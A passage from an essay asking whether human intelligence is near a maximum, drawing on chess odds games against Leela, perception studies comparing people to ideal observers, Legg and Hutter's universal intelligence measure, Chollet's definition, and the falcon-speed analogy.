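| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
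| A rook | Mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A queen | Bullet (about a minute) | Hikaru Nakamura | Drew the match |
| A queen, with the opponent missing a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 20–14 |

The slow games come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The organizers offered prize money and ruled out cheating, so the event is better evidence than casual online games. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a single home computer. No one who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy score below 97 per cent on Lichess, and some players lost with scores above 90 per cent. Leela also won both games it started without a knight, one of them against the highest-rated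 player there, an international master.

The Nakamura results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the bots on his own computers and also wrote the tournament report, so most of the evidence comes from someone with a stake in the project. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts thousands of online games by handicap and by the human player's rating, and warns that its figures are probably biased in Leela's favour.

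The last row is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over thirty blitz games. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at 3+1, and only Xiong managed it, after a losing score on his first day.

These results count against one argument, made before the bots existed, for modest expectations of superintelligence. Its premises were that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, was rated about 3500 and that a pawn was worth about 200 rating points. Losing a queen should then lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, to 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it.

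That estimate is off by more than 800 points for today's odds bots at blitz. A post in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2350 to break even when Leela starts without its queen and each side has five minutes, or three minutes plus two seconds per move. A 2500-rated grandmaster should score about 70 per cent against it. In one-minute games, only Nakamura seemed to be at the break-even level.

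The old claim may well be right for games with more time. According to the same post, strong players can win with an extra queen if they have enough time, and Kaufman expects Leela's results to get worse with every added minute. The claim may also be right about AlphaZero, which used the kind of search that stopped helping in Joshi's experiment. The mistake was to treat a queen as worth a fixed number of rating points. It is worth less when the opponent has to find fifty good moves in three minutes against a program that plays to make those moves hard to find.

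So people are further from the maximum at beating fallible opponents than the usual ratings suggest, especially when short of time. But the handicap games show that a large advantage in skill doesn't overcome every disadvantage.

### Positions that people judge better

Engines have weaknesses too, including some that are obvious to a beginner. A *fortress* is a position where the side with fewer pieces has a defence that the other side can't break. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives an example in which White has extra rooks but no way through, while Black can keep moving the king safely back and forth. A person can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish counts the extra material, searches many moves ahead without finding a problem, and rates White as winning until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule.

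A reader explains in the comments that the developers haven't fixed this because they accept a change to Stockfish only if it passes a long series of games between the old and new versions. Fortresses are rare, so detecting them hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra code. The reader thinks a slightly weaker engine without this flaw would be fairly easy to make. If so, the flaw comes more from what the developers chose to optimize than from any limit on machines.

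Leela has a different weakness. *Chess AI* (2021) tested it on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed ending that the former world champion Mikhail Tal is said to have solved during a walk in the park. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the forced checkmate. It devoted 92.5 per cent of its search to a tempting capture and only 7.4 per cent to the correct first move. The winning line includes a bishop sacrifice that looks pointless until the whole checkmate is visible, so little prompted the engine to search that line further.

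Go programs have a worse problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. It won more than 97 per cent of its games by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly rated as safe, then capturing the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. The trained program plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily.

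These cases show that superhuman engines are still below the task maximum and that people can see some things the engines miss. They don't show that people are any closer to the maximum in ordinary games. An engine can misjudge fortresses and still beat Carlsen because he can rarely steer the game into one. People misjudge fortresses too, and for more than a century they wrongly believed that the Kling and Horwitz position was one.

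### Tasks where people come close

The best evidence for near-perfect human performance comes from studies of perception. Researchers compare people with an *ideal observer*, a mathematical model that makes the best possible decisions from the information in a stimulus.

In one kind of experiment, a person sees two screens of television snow, one of which also contains a faint patch of light, and has to choose the screen with the patch. Even the best possible observer makes mistakes, because random snow sometimes looks more like a patch than the real patch does. Because the experimenter controls the snow, they can calculate exactly how often that observer would be right.

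Researchers measure sensitivity with a number called d′, the distance between "patch" and "no patch" in units of the random variation. They then define *efficiency* as

efficiency = (d′ of the person / d′ of the ideal observer)²

An efficiency of 50 per cent means that the ideal observer needs only half the signal energy to do as well as the person. If the ideal observer chooses the correct screen 92 per cent of the time, a person with 50 per cent efficiency still does so 84 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent efficiency, the person is right 62 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

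People do very well on some simple tasks. In *Efficiency of Human Visual Signal Discrimination* (1981), Arthur Burgess and colleagues measured efficiencies above 50 per cent for simple patterns in noise. Horace Barlow found about 50 per cent in 1978 for noticing that one cloud of dots was denser than another. In 1979, he and Barrie Reeves found about 25 per cent for detecting mirror symmetry in random dots.

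Efficiency is much lower for more complicated things. Denis Pelli and his colleagues found that people identify single letters in ordinary typefaces with an efficiency of roughly 10 per cent. In *The Remarkable Inefficiency of Word Recognition* (2003), Pelli, Bart Farell and Deborah Moore showed that efficiency is inversely proportional to word length, even for the most common English words, so people identify a five-letter word with about a fifth of the efficiency of a single letter. Bosco Tjan and colleagues (1995) found efficiencies of about 3 to 8 per cent for recognizing simple three-dimensional objects in noise.

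Human vision comes within a factor of two of the maximum on a few tasks but falls short by a factor of ten or more on others, so it is not close to the maximum in general.

### Combining sight and touch

*Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion* (2002), by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, is probably the best-known study of near-optimal perception. Participants judged the height of a virtual ridge, which they saw through stereo glasses and felt between finger and thumb through forces from small robotic arms. The ridge was simulated, so the experimenters could make it look slightly taller than it felt. They could also blur the visual information by adding noise.

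If each sense gives an unbiased estimate with its own random error, the best combination is a weighted average. With σ_V for the typical error of vision and σ_T for that of touch, the best weight for vision is

w_V = σ_T² / (σ_V² + σ_T²)

and the variance of the combined estimate is

σ² = σ_V² σ_T² / (σ_V² + σ_T²)

Suppose vision is typically off by 3 millimetres and touch by 4. Vision should then get a weight of 16/25, or 0.64, and touch the remaining 0.36. The combined error is 2.4 millimetres, smaller than the error from either sense alone.

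Ernst and Banks first measured how well people judged height by sight alone and by touch alone. They used those errors to predict the judgements of someone who combined the two senses optimally, and people using both senses matched the predictions closely. People relied mainly on vision when the image was clear, and shifted towards touch as the experimenters added noise to the image.

This impressive result concerns only one step of the task. The formula takes the errors of human vision and touch as given and calculates the best way to combine them. Someone with better eyes would have a higher maximum, and an engineer with callipers would measure the heights more accurately than anyone in the experiment. The study shows that people waste very little of the information that reaches this step, but it doesn't show that their judgments of height are close to the best possible.

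### Everyday predictions

Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum made a similar claim about reasoning in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006). They asked people questions such as how long an 18-year-old man would live, how much a film would eventually make given its earnings so far, and how long a cake would stay in the oven given how long it had already been there.

The best answer depends on how such quantities are distributed in the world. Let t be the amount so far and T the total. If someone comes across the process at a random moment, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence) gives

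p(T | t) ∝ p(T) / T, for T ≥ t

On this account, the best prediction is the median of that distribution. Life spans cluster around an average, so the best prediction stays near that average until the person is already old. Film earnings follow a power law, with p(T) proportional to T^(−γ), so the best prediction is the earnings so far multiplied by a constant, 2^(1/γ). For the terms of members of the US House of Representatives, the best prediction is roughly the time served so far plus a constant number of years.

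Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real data for most of these quantities and compared the optimal predictions with people's median answers. The two were close for films, poems, life spans, cakes and political careers. People overestimated the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, though their answers had the right general pattern.

The median answer is weak evidence of how well individuals predict. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* (Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei, 2008) showed that a crowd could produce the same medians if each person remembered just two examples. Someone who knew the baking times of only two cakes would often give a poor answer, but the errors would cancel out across the group. The spread of the real answers also fitted this explanation better than the assumption that everyone knew the full distribution.

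Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish replied in *The Wisdom of Individuals* (2009) with an experiment that fed each person's predictions back to that person as new questions. The results suggested that individuals knew considerably more than two examples, so the two-example model seems too pessimistic. But the experiment doesn't show that each person's predictions are close to optimal.

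In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued more broadly that researchers choose tasks where people do well, and that researchers have enough freedom in defining the optimal model to make many kinds of behaviour fit. In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many experiments in which people fell short of the optimum, including some on combining information from different senses.

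The way a question is put can greatly affect how well people answer it. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in a thousand and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. The answer is about 2 per cent. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95 per cent. The calculation also uses Bayes' rule, and is no more complicated than the one for sight and touch.

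### What separates the two groups

Evolution is an obvious explanation. Our ancestors used their eyes and hands for millions of years, while chess is only about 1,500 years old. Slate Star Codex compares a person playing chess to a child whose powerful gaming computer can run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs only a few operations per second. Similarly, a brain that evolved for moving through trees might have to imitate a chess computer very inefficiently.

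This fits the contrast between catching a ball and multiplying two-digit numbers, but other evidence doesn't fit so well. People in these experiments recognized solid objects less efficiently than letters, even though recognizing objects is an ancient skill and letters are a recent invention. Practice within a lifetime matters too. Monica Gori and colleagues (2008) found that children don't combine sight and touch in the optimal way until they are about eight. The Slate Star Codex essay itself raises the objection that driving ought to use the brain's purpose-built machinery, yet people differ widely in how well they drive.

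Search depth explains more of the difference. Judging the height of a ridge takes one decision, so a small error stays small, but to win with a queen against a rook, Browne had to make dozens of decisions in a row, and the errors added up. A player who finds an adequate move 99 per cent of the time has only about a 61 per cent chance of getting through fifty moves without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 95 per cent.

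Depth of planning can't fully explain why people fall short, since they also fall short at reading words, which takes a fraction of a second and involves no planning. But a word, like a chess position, has parts that must be considered together. Pelli and his colleagues concluded that people must detect each simple feature separately before they can recognize the word, which wastes the information in how the features go together. People seem to come closest to the maximum when they need to combine only a few quantities, and to fall further behind as the number of interacting parts grows, though this pattern comes from only a handful of studies and isn't an established law.

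The choice of task also matters for both sides of the argument. A reader commenting on the Slate Star Codex essay points out that we hold contests between people and computers only where both have a plausible chance of winning. We don't hold them in compiling spreadsheets, for example. Chess is therefore not a random sample of the things people do, and neither are judgements of dots and ridges.

The studies also measure people against different maxima. The chess studies use the task maximum, while Ernst and Banks used the best result available to someone with the same noisy senses. A chess study like theirs would record which positions a grandmaster looked at and how accurately he judged each one, then test whether he chose the best move that this information allowed. He might do almost perfectly on that test and still lose every game to Stockfish.

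## Whether intelligence in general has a maximum

Chess has a maximum because its rules define winning. Nobody has written such rules for thinking in general, so the second step of the ceiling argument depends on how we define intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most exact definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula in 2007.

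### Averaging over every environment

In Legg and Hutter's theory, an *environment* is anything that an agent can act on and receive observations and rewards from, such as a board game, a maze or a stock market. Their *universal intelligence measure*, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is an agent's average success over all the environments that a computer program could simulate, with the simpler ones weighted more:

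Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from everything it has seen so far. Each μ is one environment, and Σ means we sum over all of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. If tic-tac-toe took 100 bits and chess took 110, tic-tac-toe would count 1,024 times as much.

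The score is a weighted total, and it can't exceed 1 because no agent earns more than 1 in any environment and the weights never add up to more than 1. The weights are limited because no program on the list may be the beginning of another, which lets the computer detect where each one ends. If "0" is a complete program, no other program can start with 0, so it uses up half of the total weight available. If "10" is another, it uses up a quarter. The remaining programs have to share what is left, however long the list grows.

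An agent that Hutter named AIXI has the highest possible Υ. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives the shorter ones more weight. It then works out how much reward each possible plan would bring under each program, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted average reward.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate K for every text. If one could, a short program could go through all possible texts in order, find the first one that no program under a million bits can print, and print it. But that program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. AIXI has the same problem, because some of the programs it considers run forever without producing another observation, and no method can identify all of them in advance.

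In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter concludes that agents in a computable universe can get ever closer to AIXI's score but never reach it. On this account, the second step of the ceiling argument is true, but partly because Legg and Hutter capped the reward in each environment at 1 when they built the measure. If one agent makes ten inventions in an environment and another makes ten million, both results still have to be scored between 0 and 1.

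### The weights decide who is near

Three environments are enough to show how much depends on the weights. Suppose that a person and a machine get these results:

| | First environment | Second | Third | Score with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Score with weights 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Machine | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The person gets 71 per cent of the machine's score with the first set of weights and 90 per cent with the second, although neither's abilities have changed.

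The machine stays ahead because it does better in all three environments. A specialist's rank can change with the weights. A specialist that scored 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 would get 0.55 with the first weights, slightly less than the person. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, it would get 0.76 and the person 0.42.

Legg and Hutter let K determine the weights, but the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which they call the *reference machine*. In a language with a one-letter command for "simulate a game of chess", chess is extremely simple. A short translation program lets one language imitate another, so changing the language changes K by at most the length of the translator. But even a translator of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

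In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) explains why the choice of language matters more for acting than for predicting. If the language changes, a program that only predicts a sequence will make a fixed number of extra errors before the data outweigh its starting assumptions. An agent that acts also decides which data it gets, so it may never discover that its assumptions were wrong.

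In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter constructed reference machines on which AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from a particular routine will lead to zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings some reward, AIXI never departs from it, so it never learns that this belief is false. The routine can be almost anything a computer can carry out. They also proved that for any computable agent, however unintelligent, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible.

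These languages are artificial, and a defender of the measure could insist on a plain one. But nobody has shown which language is right, and many reasonable choices would give different weights. Every choice still has a highest score. How close people come to it depends on the choice, so anyone who says that people are near the top must first defend a particular set of weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that anyone could measure general intelligence with a single number. To do so, one would have to list every kind of task, weight each by importance, and combine the results. But if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they write, some equally plausible Model Y will give it a very different number. They add that people tend to choose tasks that people are good at. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate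 a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and few of us would think to put those on the list.

Bennett tries to find a limit that doesn't depend on a reference machine. He starts from a fixed body or computer that can register and do only a finite number of things. The learner sees examples of correct behaviour and must choose among the rules that fit them. Bennett proposes choosing the *weakest* rule, the one no more specific than the examples require. If a shop accepted your card on Monday and Tuesday, "pay by card" is weaker than "pay by card on Mondays and Tuesdays", and it also applies on Wednesday.

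Bennett proves that no other way of choosing learns from fewer examples than his, provided that all tasks are equally likely. He defends that assumption by arguing that any other would mean the environment favored some goals over others. But weighting all tasks equally is still a choice of weights, and no animal or machine faces all possible tasks equally often. His limit also applies to one particular body, which makes it a design maximum. He expects general AI to be more limited than theorists have supposed, but he gives no figure for how close people are to any limit.

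### Stretching the scale

Hutter points out another difficulty, using a chess program that improves steadily. Let I be its intelligence, with 1 for perfect play. On this scale, the program approaches 1 but cannot exceed it. But we could also measure the same play by 1/(1 − I). Then a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and one at 0.999 scores 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection.

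The second scale works like the pharmacist's average number of prescriptions per error, so it is not a trick, though it may look like one. In the example with three environments, the person scored 0.84 and the machine 0.93 under the second set of weights. On the second scale, those scores become about 6.3 and 14.3, so the person's score falls from 90 per cent of the machine's to less than half.

Hutter prefers the original scale. He finds it more natural to say that a gain of 0.001 makes the program only a tiny bit more intelligent, and that perfection is a thousand times better than 0.001 but not infinitely better. That seems reasonable for chess, but less so if I is the probability that a bridge will stay up, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 prevents nine out of ten collapses.

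An unbounded score can also be converted into a bounded one. If x can grow from zero without limit, x/(1 + x) still stays below 1. Neither conversion changes the order of the agents, so we don't need to choose a scale to ask whether there is an agent that no other agent outscores. We do need to choose one to ask whether people are close to that agent.

Hutter asks where people fall on the Υ scale. He writes that we tend to believe we are far from the top, but that behaviour people once called irrational often turns out to make sense given the right goal, so we may already be nearly optimal at achieving our goals. He doubts this but says he can't rule it out. Elsewhere, he calls it unlikely that people are just below an upper bound, and he sees no good argument for placing us near the top of even what biology could produce.

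The point about goals is weaker than it sounds. If we can choose the goal after watching the behaviour, every agent counts as close to optimal, since we can say that a player who always loses was trying to lose. We have to know the goal independently of the behaviour. For example, Walter Browne was clearly trying to win when he failed to beat a rook with a queen.

### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A programmer can give a chess program as much skill as she likes by supplying chess knowledge or letting it practise for billions of games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and ways of training, his formula for a system that reaches a given level of skill is

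intelligence = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that the learner can't get from the simplest rule that fits the training examples. *Priors* are the share the learner already had at the start, and *experience* is the useful information it received while learning. According to the notes in *chollet general intelligence test*, if two systems do equally well on a task, the one that started with less knowledge counts as more intelligent.

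Suppose two students learn the same game to the same standard, so an observer who only watched them play afterwards would rate them equal. The game's generalization difficulty is 0.6. The first student has priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.3, so her score is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2. The second has priors of 0.4 and needs experience of 0.8, so his score is 0.6/(0.4 + 0.8), or 0.5.

In 2026 Chollet used this idea to argue that intelligence has a ceiling. In the main passage of his post, quoted by Towell in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he says it is a misconception to think of intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height, with a future AI perhaps having an IQ of 10,000. He calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since any further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly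 spherical. By Towell's account, Chollet thinks human intelligence is already fairly close to that bound.

Chollet accepts that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he regards these as separate from intelligence, and as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools," such as notebooks and databases.

A guessing game shows why learning might have a limit of this kind. Someone picks one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and you try to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The best question halves the number of candidates, so you need ten. If you need twelve, you could eliminate two by thinking better, but no amount of computing power would eliminate a third, because nine answers don't contain enough information to identify the rule.

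But the limit changes with what the learner can assume. Suppose one of the rules comes up half the time and the others are equally likely. The best strategy is to ask about the common rule first, which takes one question half the time and about eleven otherwise, for an average of six. A learner who always takes ten questions does as well as possible in the first version of the game, but does poorly in this one.

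According to Towell, the theoretical optimum for Chollet's ratio is Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses. This method weights possible explanations by the length of their programs. If Towell is right, the ratio has the same problem of choosing a language. Chollet also has not derived the limit from his formula. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue by the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich, notes that Chollet proves no theorems about his definition, and calls the formal version unconvincing and in a sense not even sound. It adds that the definition leaves out computation, though an efficient system might also use less of it.

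Nobody has measured how close people are to the best possible ratio. The closest evidence comes from research on ideal observers, in which people came much closer to the maximum with faint patterns than with solid objects. Those studies are about vision, and learning may be different, but they don't suggest that people are equally close to the maximum at every task.

Towell says that Chollet's claim is supported by ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test this kind of learning. People score about 85 per cent, and Towell reports much lower scores for AI systems. But in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported, in "Claude Opus 5", that the model scored 97.5 per cent on the original version of the test, so scores on that version no longer show that people are ahead. The result doesn't refute Chollet, because his ratio divides by experience, and the model learned from far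 more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### Near the best at what?

Towell accepts that people are close to the limit for learning from few examples, but argues that this doesn't make human intelligence nearly optimal in general. He relies first on the *no free lunch theorem*, which states that no method is best across all possible problems. For example, if all eight strings of three zeros and ones are equally likely, knowing the first two digits doesn't help you predict the third, so every method is right half the time. A method can do better only if some strings are more common than others, and it will then do worse where those rare strings are common.

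Towell concludes that evolution made human intelligence strong only on the kinds of problems our ancestors faced, and that the theorem guarantees weaknesses elsewhere. The theorem is too weak to support this conclusion because it averages over all possible problems, and nearly all of those have no pattern for anyone to find. The weaknesses might be in worlds that nobody will ever encounter. To show that people fall short on problems that matter, we need examples of such problems.

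Towell's example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on how the chemical units in a long chain interact. Researchers spent decades trying to predict these shapes with supercomputers before DeepMind's AlphaFold did it well. Towell attributes the difficulty to people being able to hold only about seven things in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but someone reading it still has to think about them a few at a time and may miss any pattern that involves all of them.

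That isn't true of every pattern. For example, a light might be on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. You can't tell whether it's on by looking at any 499 of them. But a person who knows the rule can go down the row, keeping track only of whether the count so far is odd or even. External memory works well when you already have a method for using it.

Finding the method is harder. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose seven variables out of 500, and checking them all at one per second would take 47 million years. So a limit on working memory can limit what people discover, even if they have unlimited paper.

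Chollet could reply that people did solve protein folding, since they built AlphaFold. But if AlphaFold counts as a human tool, so does every other machine people build, including a superintelligence. The claim that people are near the maximum then means only that people plus all possible machines are near it. If the tools don't count, Chollet can't use them to dismiss the machines' advantages. To compare people with machines, we have to decide which tools belong to the person and apply that decision throughout the ceiling argument.

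### Many abilities and no single scale

Kelly rejects the idea of a scale of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium, he asks how anyone would rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He thinks intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, each with its own limit, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

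If Kelly is right, forecasters can't plot machine intelligence as a single curve that rises past the human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about an intelligence explosion, arguing that without an ordering from less to more intelligent, there is no quantity that could grow exponentially.

But the objection weakens the ceiling argument just as much. If intelligence has no single scale, people can't be near the top of it. Kelly says he is setting this problem aside when he asks whether the limit might be us. Without a single scale, the claim that people are near the maximum has to be made for one ability at a time, and Kelly himself says machines are ahead in some, including arithmetic and memory.

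We also don't need a single scale to say that one mind is better than another. The machine in the example with three environments did better than the person in each of them, so it scores higher overall whatever weights we give them. To call a system a *superintelligence* is to say that it far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. This is a claim of the same kind, so it is meaningful without a single scale, though it could be false.

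Kelly argues that engineers can't optimize everything at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each task. After two hundred years of industry, no single machine can do every physical task an average person does, though different machines can beat people at running, lifting and cutting.

Trade-offs like this limit what a designer can do with fixed resources. A penknife's saw is worse than a carpenter's saw, but a van can carry both a good saw and a good knife. Likewise, a machine with far more computation than a brain could beat people at many things without being the best possible machine at any of them. It could also use specialist programs, as people use calculators.

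The abilities may also be connected. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) compares intelligence to strength. When we say that Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother, we mean that he would beat her at free weights, weight machines and many other things, and that these results tend to go together. We don't mean that he has more of some pure essence of strength. On this view, words like "strength" and "intelligence" are useful because they stand for sets of correlated abilities.

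Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Someone who multiplies large numbers in their head is probably good at other mathematics, but a pocket calculator isn't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that look just as easy to us. The Go engines that misjudge a ring of stones fit this description well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a few silly mistakes don't show that a system lacks great general ability, and that a high score on one kind of test doesn't show that it has such ability.

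Kelly also asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. Kurzweil answered that intelligence has a hierarchy of levels and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponentially growing effort adds levels only at a steady rate. Kelly takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Whether he is right depends on how much an extra level is worth, as with Elo points in chess, and neither gives a way to measure that.

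### Minds that can understand anything

Another version of the ceiling argument doesn't rely on a score. Any computer with enough memory and time can run every program that any other computer can run. Alan Turing described a very simple machine with this property in 1936. Later computers are faster and store more, but they can't calculate anything that his machine couldn't. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that minds cross a similar threshold. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, nothing could surpass us except in speed and memory.

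The science fiction writer Greg Egan holds a similar view. In an interview, he said that his 1988 Amiga could in principle do any calculation his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that people could likewise come to understand anything a billion-year-old alien civilization told them, given enough time and a very large notebook.

If physics is computable, a superintelligence's thinking is some computation, and a person with enough paper, pencils and time can carry out any computation. So a person could go through every step of the superintelligence's thinking, and no agent could grasp a concept that no human could ever grasp. On this view, an ordinary person is closer to the best possible mind than to a honeybee, because the bee is below the threshold. An ant's nervous system may have enough parts to make a universal computer, but nobody can teach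 an ant to use it as one.

This would explain why Walsh's dog wouldn't learn chess by thinking faster, and why people might learn anything by thinking for longer. But someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle illustrated this by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Someone could also work through AlphaFold's arithmetic by hand and never understand why the protein folds as it does.

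No one has proved a theorem about learners to match Turing's about computers. If the threshold for understanding is sharp, it should be possible to say which people have crossed it. Some adults never master algebra despite years of lessons. Deutsch would attribute this to their ideas and interests. If he is wrong about them, either some people are below the threshold or the ability to understand comes in degrees, in which case there may be degrees above ours.

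Kelly thinks we may be at the limit, but he makes the strongest objection to this argument for it. He points out in his essay that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory, and that real thinkers never have unlimited amounts of either. He is answering people who expect silicon to reproduce human thought, but the objection applies equally to the idea that people could reproduce a machine's. Someone who did one step of arithmetic a second, sixteen hours a day for eighty years, would complete about 1.7 billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second.

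Hutter considers what people could understand if intelligence had a bound and we were not too far below it. Minds at the bound would differ only in speed and in the information they had. For a while, slower observers could record what the faster minds did and play it back in slow motion. But if machines ran a thousand times faster than we do, one day of their activity would take nearly three years to watch. At a million times faster, it would take about 2,700 years.

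Even if the universality argument is sound, it doesn't support the last step of the ceiling argument. If it is sound, minds above the threshold differ only in speed and memory, and more computation provides both. A machine that thought like a good scientist but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds. Its owners could copy it in minutes, whereas each new surgeon takes years to train. They could also bring its copies up to the best standard that any person or machine had reached in each field. None of these advantages would require thoughts that people couldn't follow.

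History supports this reply, because societies have changed enormously while human brains have stayed much the same. Hutter cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. In a century, an economy grows by about 8 per cent at the farming rate and a hundredfold at the industrial rate. The difference came from better tools and methods, larger populations and accumulated knowledge, none of which required humans to become more intelligent as a species.

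Speed also has a drawback. Hutter imagines an agent that thinks faster while its surroundings stay the same. It has more time to think between observations, so it should make better decisions, but from its own point of view, new information arrives more slowly. He suspects that there is a limit to how much even a very fast thinker can do with limited information, though he finds this much less clear than the opposite case, in which an agent receives more information than it can process.

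## The falcon's speed as an argument about limits

Without an agreed measure of intelligence, nobody can simply look up how far people are from the top. The falcon analogy avoids this problem by starting from something that is easy to measure. As an argument, it has three steps:

1. Evolution's fastest animal, the peregrine falcon, is far slower than machines that engineers have built.
2. The same process, working with the same kinds of living material, produced the human brain.
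3. So the most intelligent animal is probably also far below what engineers could build.

*Human-level is not the limit* argues for the second step without using the falcon. It argues that evolution can't plan ahead and that people are just the first generally intelligent design that worked, so there is no reason to expect that design to be close to the best. How much the falcon analogy adds to this argument depends on why falcons aren't faster and whether the same reasons apply to brains.

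### How fast falcons and machines go

The usual figure for the falcon's top speed comes from 2005, when the falconer Ken Franklin went skydiving with a peregrine to measure it. Outside My Window (2023), a birdwatching blog, gives the result as 389 km/h, or 108 metres per second. The bird reportedly carried a small recording altimeter like the ones skydivers wear. *Physics-based simulations of aerial attacks by peregrine falcons* (Mills, Hildenbrandt and colleagues, 2018) attributes a dive at the same speed to an unpublished National Geographic study, and adds that no peer-reviewed article had yet measured a falcon's peak speed.

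Researchers have measured slower dives more carefully. In *Diving speeds and angles of a gyrfalcon (Falco rusticolus)*, Tucker, Cade and Tucker (1998) used an optical tracking device to follow a trained gyrfalcon, a larger relative of the peregrine, through eleven dives to its falconer. In the seven fastest, it reached 52 to 58 m/s (187 to 209 km/h), then increased its drag and held its speed for up to a few seconds before slowing down. The researchers calculated that it could have passed 70 m/s (252 km/h) if it had kept accelerating, and they think wild falcons may do so in long, steep dives.

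Wild falcons are hard to measure because nobody knows where they will dive. *Diving-flight aerodynamics of a peregrine falcon (Falco peregrinus)* (Ponitz, Schmitz and colleagues, 2014) states that peregrines can exceed 320 km/h, but that free-roaming birds can't be measured precisely at such speeds. The researchers therefore trained peregrines to dive down the face of a dam, which gave the high-speed cameras a fixed background that the open sky lacks (PLOS, 2014). But the bird was flying at only about 20 to 22 m/s (72 to 79 km/h) as it pulled out of the dive. In the 1980s Thomas Alerstam tracked wild peregrines by radar, and the fastest dive he recorded was about 39 m/s (140 km/h).

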